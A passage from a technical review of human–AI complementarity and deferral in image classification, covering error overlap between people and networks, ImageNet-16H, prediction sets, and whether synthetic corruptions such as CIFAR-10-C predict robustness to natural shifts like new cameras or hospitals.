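*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) provides a real example with clean pictures. GoogLeNet and a person with a little practice each labelled the same 258 pictures. Both were right on 219, only the person on 8, only the network on 24, and neither on 7. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 2 pictures, and κ is 0.25. The person made 31 mistakes and the network made 15, but the person could still have corrected 8 of the network's mistakes.

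Geirhos and colleagues used harder pictures, in which an object has the surface texture of a different object. The table gives their κ for three pairs, and the other columns show what each value would imply if both members of the pair were right 70 percent of the time.

| Pair | κ | Only the expert right | Both wrong | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.07 | 19.5% | 10.5% | 0.19 |
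| Two people | 0.33 | 14.1% | 15.9% | 0.13 |
| Two networks | 0.71 | 6.1% | 23.9% | 0.06 |

At equal accuracy, a person could therefore correct about three times as many of the network's mistakes as another network could.

The results for noise are similar. On uniform noise and 11 other kinds of alteration, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found that the mistakes of people and networks overlapped much less than those of different people, and that more accurate networks were no closer to people. On the unusual distortions in *LAION-C*, κ between people and networks ranged from 0 to 0.4. Dodge and Karam also found little correlation between people and networks on noisy pictures, but they compared which wrong labels each chose, not which pictures each got wrong.

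A person who is less accurate than the network can still be useful if their errors overlap little. Suppose the network is right on 90 percent of noisy pictures and the person on 80 percent. If κ is 0.1, the person is right on about two thirds of the pictures the network misses. If κ is 0.4, the person is right on only about 28 percent of them. The system still has to find those pictures, because using the person's answer for every picture would lower its accuracy to 80 percent.

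Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted 65 combinations of damage type and strength by how hard they are for people. They convert each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and compute

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{mean logit on damaged pictures} - \text{mean logit on undamaged pictures}}{\text{standard deviation on undamaged pictures}}.$$

A value of −3 means that the damage lowered performance by three times the usual spread between people on undamaged pictures. In 11 of the 65 combinations, people did not do significantly better than chance. Error overlap between people (κ) was also much lower in those combinations, but a low κ is uninformative there because two people who are guessing also make independent mistakes.

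This scale is more useful than a severity number for a consultation experiment because it shows the range in which a human expert can still help. Xu and colleagues also found that networks trained on both pictures and text made the most human-like errors, although none matched people's errors nearly as closely as two people match each other's. Human-like errors may be desirable in a model of human vision, but they leave fewer mistakes that a consulted person can correct.

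### ImageNet-16H

The studies above only compare people with networks. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) also combines them. The data set released with it, now known as ImageNet-16H, has 4,800 pictures, made by damaging each of 1,200 ImageNet photographs from 16 classes at four strengths. In all, 145 people supplied 28,997 labels, at least six per picture, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five networks labelled the same pictures.

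The images are damaged with phase noise, which shifts each wave that makes up a picture sideways by a random angle between −ω and ω degrees, where 360 degrees is a full wavelength. The strengths are ω = 80, 95, 110 and 125 degrees. The waves keep their heights but no longer line up, so edges break up into blotches.

All six people confidently recognized some pictures of cats and cars that at least four of the five networks got wrong. At least four networks recognized some pictures of boats and ovens that at most one of the six people recognized.

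The method of Kerrigan and colleagues, described in the first section, assumes that the person's answers and the network's probabilities are unrelated for pictures of the same class. Steyvers and colleagues instead estimate how they are related. Their model gives every label two scores, one for the network and one for the person. The correct label tends to score higher on both, and the two scores can be correlated, with correlation ρ. The network's scores are visible, but the person's must be inferred from the label they choose and their confidence rating. The model uses pictures with known labels to estimate ρ and each party's reliability, then computes the most probable label for a new picture.

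The table shows the accuracy of a pair of one person and one network, averaged over the five networks.

| Information used | ω = 80 | ω = 95 | ω = 110 | ω = 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two labels only | 89.5% | 85.8% | 76.9% | 63.6% |
| Labels and the person's confidence | 90.3% | 87.6% | 81.5% | 68.6% |
| Labels and the network's confidence | 92.5% | 89.5% | 83.0% | 70.7% |
| Both confidences and each party's typical mistakes | 93.3% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 74.8% |

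When only the two labels are available, the best policy in a disagreement is to follow the member that is usually right, so the accuracy in the first row should be close to that of the better member alone. The full method adds 3.8 points at the mildest noise (ω = 80) and 11.2 at the strongest (ω = 125). If the better member is the network, a consultation penalty of 0.05 on every picture would cancel the gain at the mildest noise but leave about 6 points at the strongest.

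### When the pair beats its members

Steyvers and colleagues also derived a formula for the pair's accuracy. Call a member's strength $s$ the gap between its average scores for right and wrong labels, measured in standard deviations. In this notation, the strength $r$ of a pair of one person and one network satisfies

$$r^2 = \frac{s_H^2 + s_M^2 - 2\rho\, s_H s_M}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $H$ stands for the person and $M$ for the network. With $L$ possible labels, the pair's accuracy is

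$$A = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi(x)^{L-1}\,\varphi(x-r)\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. This is the chance that the right label's combined score, which averages $r$, exceeds the scores of all $L-1$ wrong ones.

A short calculation from the first formula gives

$$r^2 - s_H^2 = \frac{(s_M-\rho s_H)^2}{1-\rho^2},$$

which is never negative, and the same holds with the two members exchanged. An ideal combination is therefore never worse than its better member. It gains nothing only when the weaker member's strength is exactly ρ times the stronger's.

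Steyvers and colleagues set a stricter test for complementarity, in which a person paired with a network must also beat a pair of people and a pair of networks. The mixed pair has an advantage because the estimated correlation between its members is lower. The correlations were about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks at the mildest noise. For predictions across all conditions, Steyvers and colleagues used 0.33, 0.62 and 0.71. With these values, if each member alone is right 80 percent of the time, the formula gives an accuracy of about 91 percent for the mixed pair, 86 percent for two people and 85 percent for two networks.

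Pairing a person with a network loses its advantage if their accuracies differ too much. For a person who is right 80 percent of the time, the formula gives a range of roughly 63 to 96 percent accuracy for the network. Below that range two people do better, and above it two networks do. For example, pairing a person with AlexNet did not always beat pairing two people. Where a network falls relative to this range depends on its training, and some versions of VGG-19 and DenseNet trained on phase noise were more accurate than people at the higher noise levels.

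*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches similar conclusions about a person who decides with the help of an AI system. Advice never raises the expected loss if the person uses it ideally. It helps less when it overlaps with what the person already knows or when the person is more skilled. If people do worse with advice than without it, the cause must be the way they use it.

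### Choosing from a short list

Later experiments on ImageNet-16H mostly leave the decision to the person and use the network to narrow the options. The designer uses pictures with known labels to find a probability threshold that the correct label passes for, say, 90 percent of them. For a new picture, the person sees every label that passes. With a threshold of 0.05, the list for the noisy frog in the first section would be cat, frog, deer and bird. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that about 90 percent of lists contain the correct label, as long as the new pictures resemble those used to set the threshold.

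*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) describes a large experiment in which people labelled these pictures with the help of such lists. On average, they were more accurate with shorter lists, unless the pictures were very easy. Under strict rules, people must choose from the list, so if 10 percent of lists lack the right label, nobody can score above 90 percent. Under lenient rules, they may ignore the list.

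*Should I stay or should I show?* uses answers given under the lenient rules to decide which pictures should come with a list of labels. Each picture has answers from 16 people, who saw lists ranging from one label to all 16. A designer can therefore compare people's answers to the same noisy picture with and without help, which is not possible with the CIFAR-10H labels.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) builds each list to maximize the chance that the person picks the right label from it, because a list with a good guarantee of containing that label is not necessarily the most helpful one. If people often confuse cats with dogs, leaving "dog" off the list for an image that is probably a cat can help more than including it for safety. These lists did better than conformal ones, but the test used a simulated person, and the method had access to the exact model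 that generated the person's choices.

Two studies from 2025 give people a larger part in the process. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* uses the network's list to choose which of several people to consult. Dang and colleagues studied a similar choice, but here all the people had seen the noisy picture. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, the person proposes labels and the program removes some or adds others. The joint lists struck a better balance than the network's own between being short and containing the right label.

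Most of these tests set the threshold and measure the result at the same noise level, which protects the guarantee. If a designer sets the threshold on clean pictures, and noise later makes the network overconfident, the right label will be missing more often than promised. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* includes a harder test, in which the noise changes from ω = 125 to ω = 95 during use and the program adjusts its thresholds as it goes.

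People must also be willing to use the help, and *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) studies whether worrying about how they look to others makes them less willing. Its participants label a picture at one of the two highest noise levels, then see a network's recommendation, which may differ from their own answer. Steyvers and colleagues avoid this problem by combining the two parties' answers statistically, without showing either party the other's answer.

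### A second network as the expert

Consulting a larger network costs less than consulting a person, and many devices already do it. A camera or phone can run the first layers of a network and get an answer from a small side branch. If the branch is confident enough, the device uses that answer. Otherwise it passes the work to a computer in the cloud, and the main drawback of consulting is the delay.

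*Early-exit deep neural networks for distorted images* (2021) shows that distortion also harms these side branches. To counter this, the paper gives the device separate branches, each trained on one type of distortion. Here too, training for the expected damage reduced the need to consult, as the device classified more of the distorted pictures itself than it did with a network trained only on undistorted ones. The tests used cloud servers in three countries, so they included realistic delays.

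The cloud computer receives the same corrupted image, and its network was often trained on similar data. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues measured how much such networks' mistakes overlap. The table gives this overlap, as κ, between a standard ResNet-50 and three other networks on four kinds of altered images.

| Second network | Sketches | Painted style | Outlines | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
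| VGG-16, same training pictures | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Vision transformer, same training pictures | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 trained on pictures in a painted style | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

A transformer shared more mistakes with the ordinary ResNet-50 than a second ResNet-50 trained on different pictures did, even though transformers and ResNets have very different designs. Different training data may therefore matter more than a different design when choosing a second network to consult. Unequal accuracy could also explain part of the low overlap, because it limits κ. If one network is right on 90 percent of pictures and another on 50 percent, κ cannot exceed 0.2, even when the better network fails only where the weaker one does.

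An ensemble consults several networks on every picture and combines their answers. If three networks are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78 percent of the time. If they all fail on the same pictures, the vote's accuracy stays at 70 percent. Geirhos and colleagues found a κ of 0.79 between two networks with quite different designs, and concluded that ensembles may be less effective than one would hope.

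### Giving the noise to Dang's experts

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how Dang and colleagues' system would perform if its experts saw the noisy pictures. Of the pictures it deferred, the learned system sent about 68 percent to an expert who knew the class, compared with about 35 percent for the simple confidence rule.

If noise cut the experts' accuracy on their own classes from about 95 to 89 percent, the same proportional drop that people showed at ±0.1, the learned system's accuracy would fall from 65.2 to about 61 percent. The confidence rule's accuracy would fall less, from 61.5 to about 60 percent, because the rule consults less often. With the penalty for consulting included, the learned system would have the higher loss, about 0.44 against 0.43. Its published advantage disappears once the experts' accuracy on their own classes drops below about 91 percent.

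The estimate assumes both systems' choices stay the same, although a system that learned from weaker experts might ask them less often. The size of the drop is also a guess, since none of these experiments tested people on CIFAR-10-C. Noise is harder to average out in such small images, so the real drop could well be larger.

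## Whether results on artificial corruptions carry over to natural changes

Software generates the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but a classifier in use faces natural changes, such as dim light, an old camera or images from a different hospital. Networks lose accuracy on both. A method that reduces the accuracy lost to artificial corruptions seems to help with natural changes mostly when the two closely resemble each other.

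### Two comparisons with different conclusions

Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They call a shift natural if the pictures are unmodified, and synthetic if someone altered existing pictures to test robustness. One of their main natural tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs for the same classes as ImageNet.

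Like Hendrycks and Dietterich with the relative corruption error, Taori and colleagues wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a curve β to ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on the shifted pictures from accuracy on the standard test. A network's effective robustness is what it achieves beyond that prediction:

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}).$$

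Suppose two networks have standard accuracies of 80 and 90 percent, and the curve predicts accuracies of 68 and 80 percent on the shifted pictures. If the networks actually get 75 and 76 percent of those pictures right, the weaker network has an effective robustness of +7 points and the stronger one has −4.

Average accuracy on image corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. At best, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

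Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) were more optimistic in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and compared networks' errors on these with errors on the four artificial blurs in ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates in percent for a ResNet-50. DeepAugment distorts training pictures by passing them through another network whose internal values have been scrambled.

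| Training | Artificial blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 |
| Larger training set (ImageNet-21K) | 59 | 54.8 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |

The methods rank similarly on artificial and real blur, so artificial blur was a fair guide to which method to choose, though a poor one to how much it would help. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix cut the error rate by 20 percentage points on artificial blur but by only 7 on real blur. The combination did not improve accuracy on clean pictures (24.2 percent errors, against 23.9 for the ordinary network), so higher general accuracy can't explain the gain on blurred ones.

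The same kinds of training barely helped when the country changed. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognize types of business from pictures of North American storefronts. The ordinary network's error rate was 27.2 percent on similar pictures, 28.6 percent on pictures from an older camera system and 56.7 percent on French storefronts. The best augmentation reduced the error rate on French storefronts only to 55.4 percent.

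The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. ImageNetV2 consists of new photographs with no particular damage, so it is a poor test of whether a network copes well with blur. Taori and colleagues also found a clear benefit from DeepAugment with AugMix, an effective robustness of 11.2 points, on a set of paintings, toys and other renditions that Hendrycks and colleagues collected. They add that a specific corruption may predict a specific natural change even though the average over many corruptions does not. A result on Gaussian noise is therefore more likely to hold for photographs from a grainy camera than for photographs from a new country.

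### Gains that depend on resemblance

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, proposed resemblance as a possible explanation for the conflict, and measured its effect on CIFAR-10-C. To describe an alteration $t$, such as a blur, they feed pictures into a network before and after the alteration and average the change in the network's last hidden layer, $h$:

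$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x)) - h(x)\big].$$

Two alterations are similar if their values of $f$ are close. The distance from a training method to a corruption $c$ is then the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest alteration in a large sample $A$ of those the method produces:

$$d(A,c) = \min_{a \in A}\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}[f(c)]\big\|.$$

They measure the distance from a test corruption to the nearest training alteration, rather than the average one, because a network needs only a few similar examples to learn from. Across 512 combinations of training alterations, a smaller distance went with fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 main corruptions. For example, laying shifted copies of a picture over one another looks much like motion blur, and training on such pictures helped networks classify motion-blurred ones. Leaving the exact test corruptions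 out of training, as Hendrycks and Dietterich ask, therefore does not guarantee that the test is unfamiliar to the network.

Mintun and colleagues then designed 30 new corruptions and selected ten unlike those in CIFAR-10-C. They chose the strengths so that an ordinary network would make about as many errors on the new set as on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives error rates in percent, and the last column is calculated from them.

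| Training | CIFAR-10-C | New corruptions | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0 | 27.1 | – |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 80% |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 70% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 33% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training pictures, lost two thirds of its advantage. It still cut the error rate from 42.9 to 9.0 percent on a new type of noise. This agrees with the finding by Laugros, Caplier and Ospici in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) that training on one noise protects against others. But Patch Gaussian raised the error rate from 42.9 to 59.5 percent on another of the new corruptions.

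AugMix kept most of a much larger gain, so some of the progress on CIFAR-10-C is general. Methods that don't rely on altered pictures may also depend less on resemblance. In *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained networks with some connections missing and repeatedly changed which ones. These networks did better than networks with all their connections on several noise-like corruptions in ImageNet-C and the ImageNet version of Mintun's set.

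### Real cameras

Noise in a photograph arises in the sensor, before the camera's software reduces noise and adjusts colours, whereas CIFAR-10-C adds noise to the finished picture. Even noise models made for a particular camera can fail to match its real noise. *SNIC* (2025), a study of simulated camera noise, ran the same noise-removal network on real and simulated noise. For an iPhone's main camera, it reports that the results differed by 5.33 decibels with the standard noise model and by 1.89 decibels after recalibration. The standard model lets noise vary with brightness, so it is already more realistic than the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C.

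The noise is also unusually strong for a photograph shrunk to CIFAR-10's size. Reducing a picture from 320 by 320 pixels to 32 by 32 by averaging blocks of 100 pixels cuts independent noise to a tenth of its strength. To end up with σ = 0.06, the level at severity 2, the original would need σ = 0.6, which would obscure most of the picture. Noise that neighbouring pixels share would shrink less, but severity 2 is still far from ordinary camera grain.

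Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested real camera effects. To build their dataset, ImageNet-ES, they displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them, with the lamps on or off and with different apertures, shutter speeds and sensor sensitivities. High sensitivity adds noise, and a slow shutter lets in more light.

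They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways. Adding AugMix and DeepAugment to simpler augmentations raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7 to 57.4 percent but lowered its accuracy on the camera pictures from 50.4 to 49.1 percent. In a separate comparison, replacing half of the fine-tuning pictures with real camera shots raised accuracy on the camera pictures from 49.6 to 55.8 percent and on ImageNet-C from 51.0 to 51.8 percent.

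Another of their results suggests the opposite. An off-the-shelf ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment correctly classified 61.4 percent of the manually exposed pictures, compared with 50.2 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. The first network was also trained on a larger set of pictures, which may explain the difference.

In a follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. The table gives accuracy in percent with the camera on automatic exposure. OpenCLIP-h was trained on about two billion captioned web pictures, and DINOv2-g on 142 million selected pictures.

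| Network | Original pictures | Photographed screen | Photographed prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 17.6 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 45.5 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 62.8 |

Large-scale training helped a great deal, but losses on the prints were still large. Both large models date from 2023, so newer ones may do better. The figures are still evidence against assuming that web training data covers every camera fault, even though Li and colleagues consider most ImageNet-C corruptions familiar to web-trained networks.

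Adapting a network during the test was also less reliable here than on artificial corruptions. On the photographed screen, a ResNet-18 got 39.2 percent of the automatically exposed pictures right. Two ways of updating its batch-normalization statistics lowered its accuracy to 30.7 and 34.2 percent, and TENT to 32.0 percent. On the prints, all three methods helped, but none raised accuracy above 20 percent.

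Evidence from driving scenes is more favourable to artificial corruptions. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene. A network's average score on the 15 main corruptions at severity 3 correlated at 0.759 with its score in real bad weather and darkness. The correlation between artificial and real snow was 0.867, but for fog it was only 0.349. Between the brightness corruption and real night scenes it was 0.270, unsurprisingly, since that corruption makes pictures lighter.

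These correlations use raw scores. As Taori and colleagues warn, a network that is better at everything will do well on both tests, so the correlation of 0.759 probably overstates how well artificial corruptions predict robustness itself.

### What this means for handing cases over

Dang and colleagues tested deferral on artificial noise, and Wundram and Baumgartner tested it on artificial noise and blur. Those experiments can't show whether a rule would still defer the right cases after a natural change, such as a move to a new hospital. Abstention experiments give part of the answer. Rabanser and Papernot used tissue images from another hospital, Cattelan and Silva used ImageNetV2, and both pairs found much the same problems with confidence as on artificial corruptions. The weaknesses of confidence may therefore carry over to natural changes more consistently than the benefits of robust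 training do.

Results on the camera pictures in ImageNet-ES support using ordinary confidence. Baek and colleagues found that confidence separated right from wrong answers more clearly than several newer scores designed to detect unknown objects. One of those, ViM, gave many wrong answers a high score under camera settings where accuracy was close to zero. A system that used ViM to decide when to consult an expert would fail to refer many of the pictures that most needed one.

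For each scene, the follow-up's system compared 27 photographs taken with different camera settings and kept the one on which the classifier was most confident. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy in percent. "Best possible" means choosing the photograph with knowledge of the correct label.

| How the system chose the shot | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.6 | 9.2 |
| Automatic exposure | 39.2 | 13.1 |
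| Highest confidence | 73.8 | 34.6 |
| Best possible | 87.9 | 52.6 |

Selecting shots by confidence captured about 60 percent or more of the possible gain over a random choice on both sets. This task is easier than deferral in one respect, because the system compares shots of the same scene, while a deferral rule must compare different scenes. Baek and colleagues warn that the method can fail when a classifier is overconfident.

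A photograph can be retaken instead of consulting an expert, which isn't possible with a fixed set of noisy image files. On the photographed screen, retaking the photograph cut the ResNet-18's error rate from 60.8 to 26.2 percent. With a consultation penalty of 0.05, this lowers the maximum gain from consulting an expert from 0.58 to 0.25.

In the same study, some of the shots that suited the classifier looked too dark or too bright for a person to make out details, while the classifier did badly on shots with settings chosen for people. A human expert might therefore be most useful on pictures that the classifier can't read. Baek and colleagues judged this from examples and did not measure people's accuracy.

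A new hospital can also change things that no amount of noise imitates, such as how common a disease is. Suppose a classifier learned where 5 percent of patients were ill and moves to a hospital where 20 percent are. The disease looks the same on a scan, and the classifier gives one patient a 30 percent chance of being ill. If that was accurate at the old hospital, the odds at the new one are

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times \frac{0.20/0.80}{0.05/0.95} \approx 2.04,$$

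which is a 67 percent chance of illness. The classifier still answers "healthy" with a confidence of 0.70, although it now has only a 33 percent chance of being right. A rule that consults a radiologist below 0.65 would keep the case. CIFAR-10-C could never reveal this fault, because every condition contains exactly 1,000 pictures of each class.

### What artificial noise offers in return

Artificially corrupted pictures, such as those in CIFAR-10-C, keep the correct labels of the clean originals, so nobody has to label them again. For natural pictures, somebody has to establish the right answer. In medicine that is often another specialist. If similar specialists supply both the reference answers and the consulted expert's answers, their shared mistakes count as correct, and consulting looks better than it is.

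Researchers can also change the strength of the noise and keep everything else fixed, so if a classifier does worse as σ rises from 0.04 to 0.06, the noise must be the cause. A drop in performance at a new hospital is harder to explain, because it could come from the scanner, the patients or the way staff position them. Stronger corruption does not necessarily make an image harder for every model, though, and *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) questions whether it does for models that combine vision and language.

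For studying deferral, the most useful feature of CIFAR-10-C is that every corrupted picture has a clean original. Suppose a classifier gets 100 clean pictures right but gets 27 of them wrong once noise is added, and the system defers 30 pictures that it didn't defer when they were clean. If 20 of those 30 are among the 27, the system has caught 20 of the mistakes that noise caused and sent 10 other pictures to an expert. Images from a new hospital's scanner have no clean originals, so a researcher could count the mistakes that the system defers but couldn't tell which ones the scanner caused.

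Zhang and colleagues used such pairs to find damage that simpler checks would have missed. Even when strong corruption reordered the concepts in one of their models, the overall size of the list of concept scores changed by less than 0.1 percent, and its entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread, hardly changed. A monitor that tracked only those two quantities would not have detected the damage. The researchers also used the pairs to identify the most stable concepts. Retraining the last layer on only those concepts raised accuracy on moderately corrupted pictures by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on the bird photographs.

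For a deferral rule, these advantages make a failure on artificial noise more informative than a success. If a rule can't tell which pictures the noise has spoiled when nothing else has changed, there is little reason to trust it in a hospital where several things change at once. A rule that passes has handled one kind of damage, and the results with Patch Gaussian show that success on one kind can be a poor predictor of success on another.

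ImageNet-ES uses a real camera and keeps many of the same advantages. Each photograph has a known label, recorded settings and an undamaged original. The settings also leave traces that a system might use. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that a simple classifier could infer sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture from a network's internal values, with accuracy well above chance. The photographs show flat pictures instead of solid objects, and the mix of classes stays fixed, so they don't reproduce the changes a classifier would face at a new hospital either. Researchers would also need to collect people's answers to the same photographs to test deferral to people.
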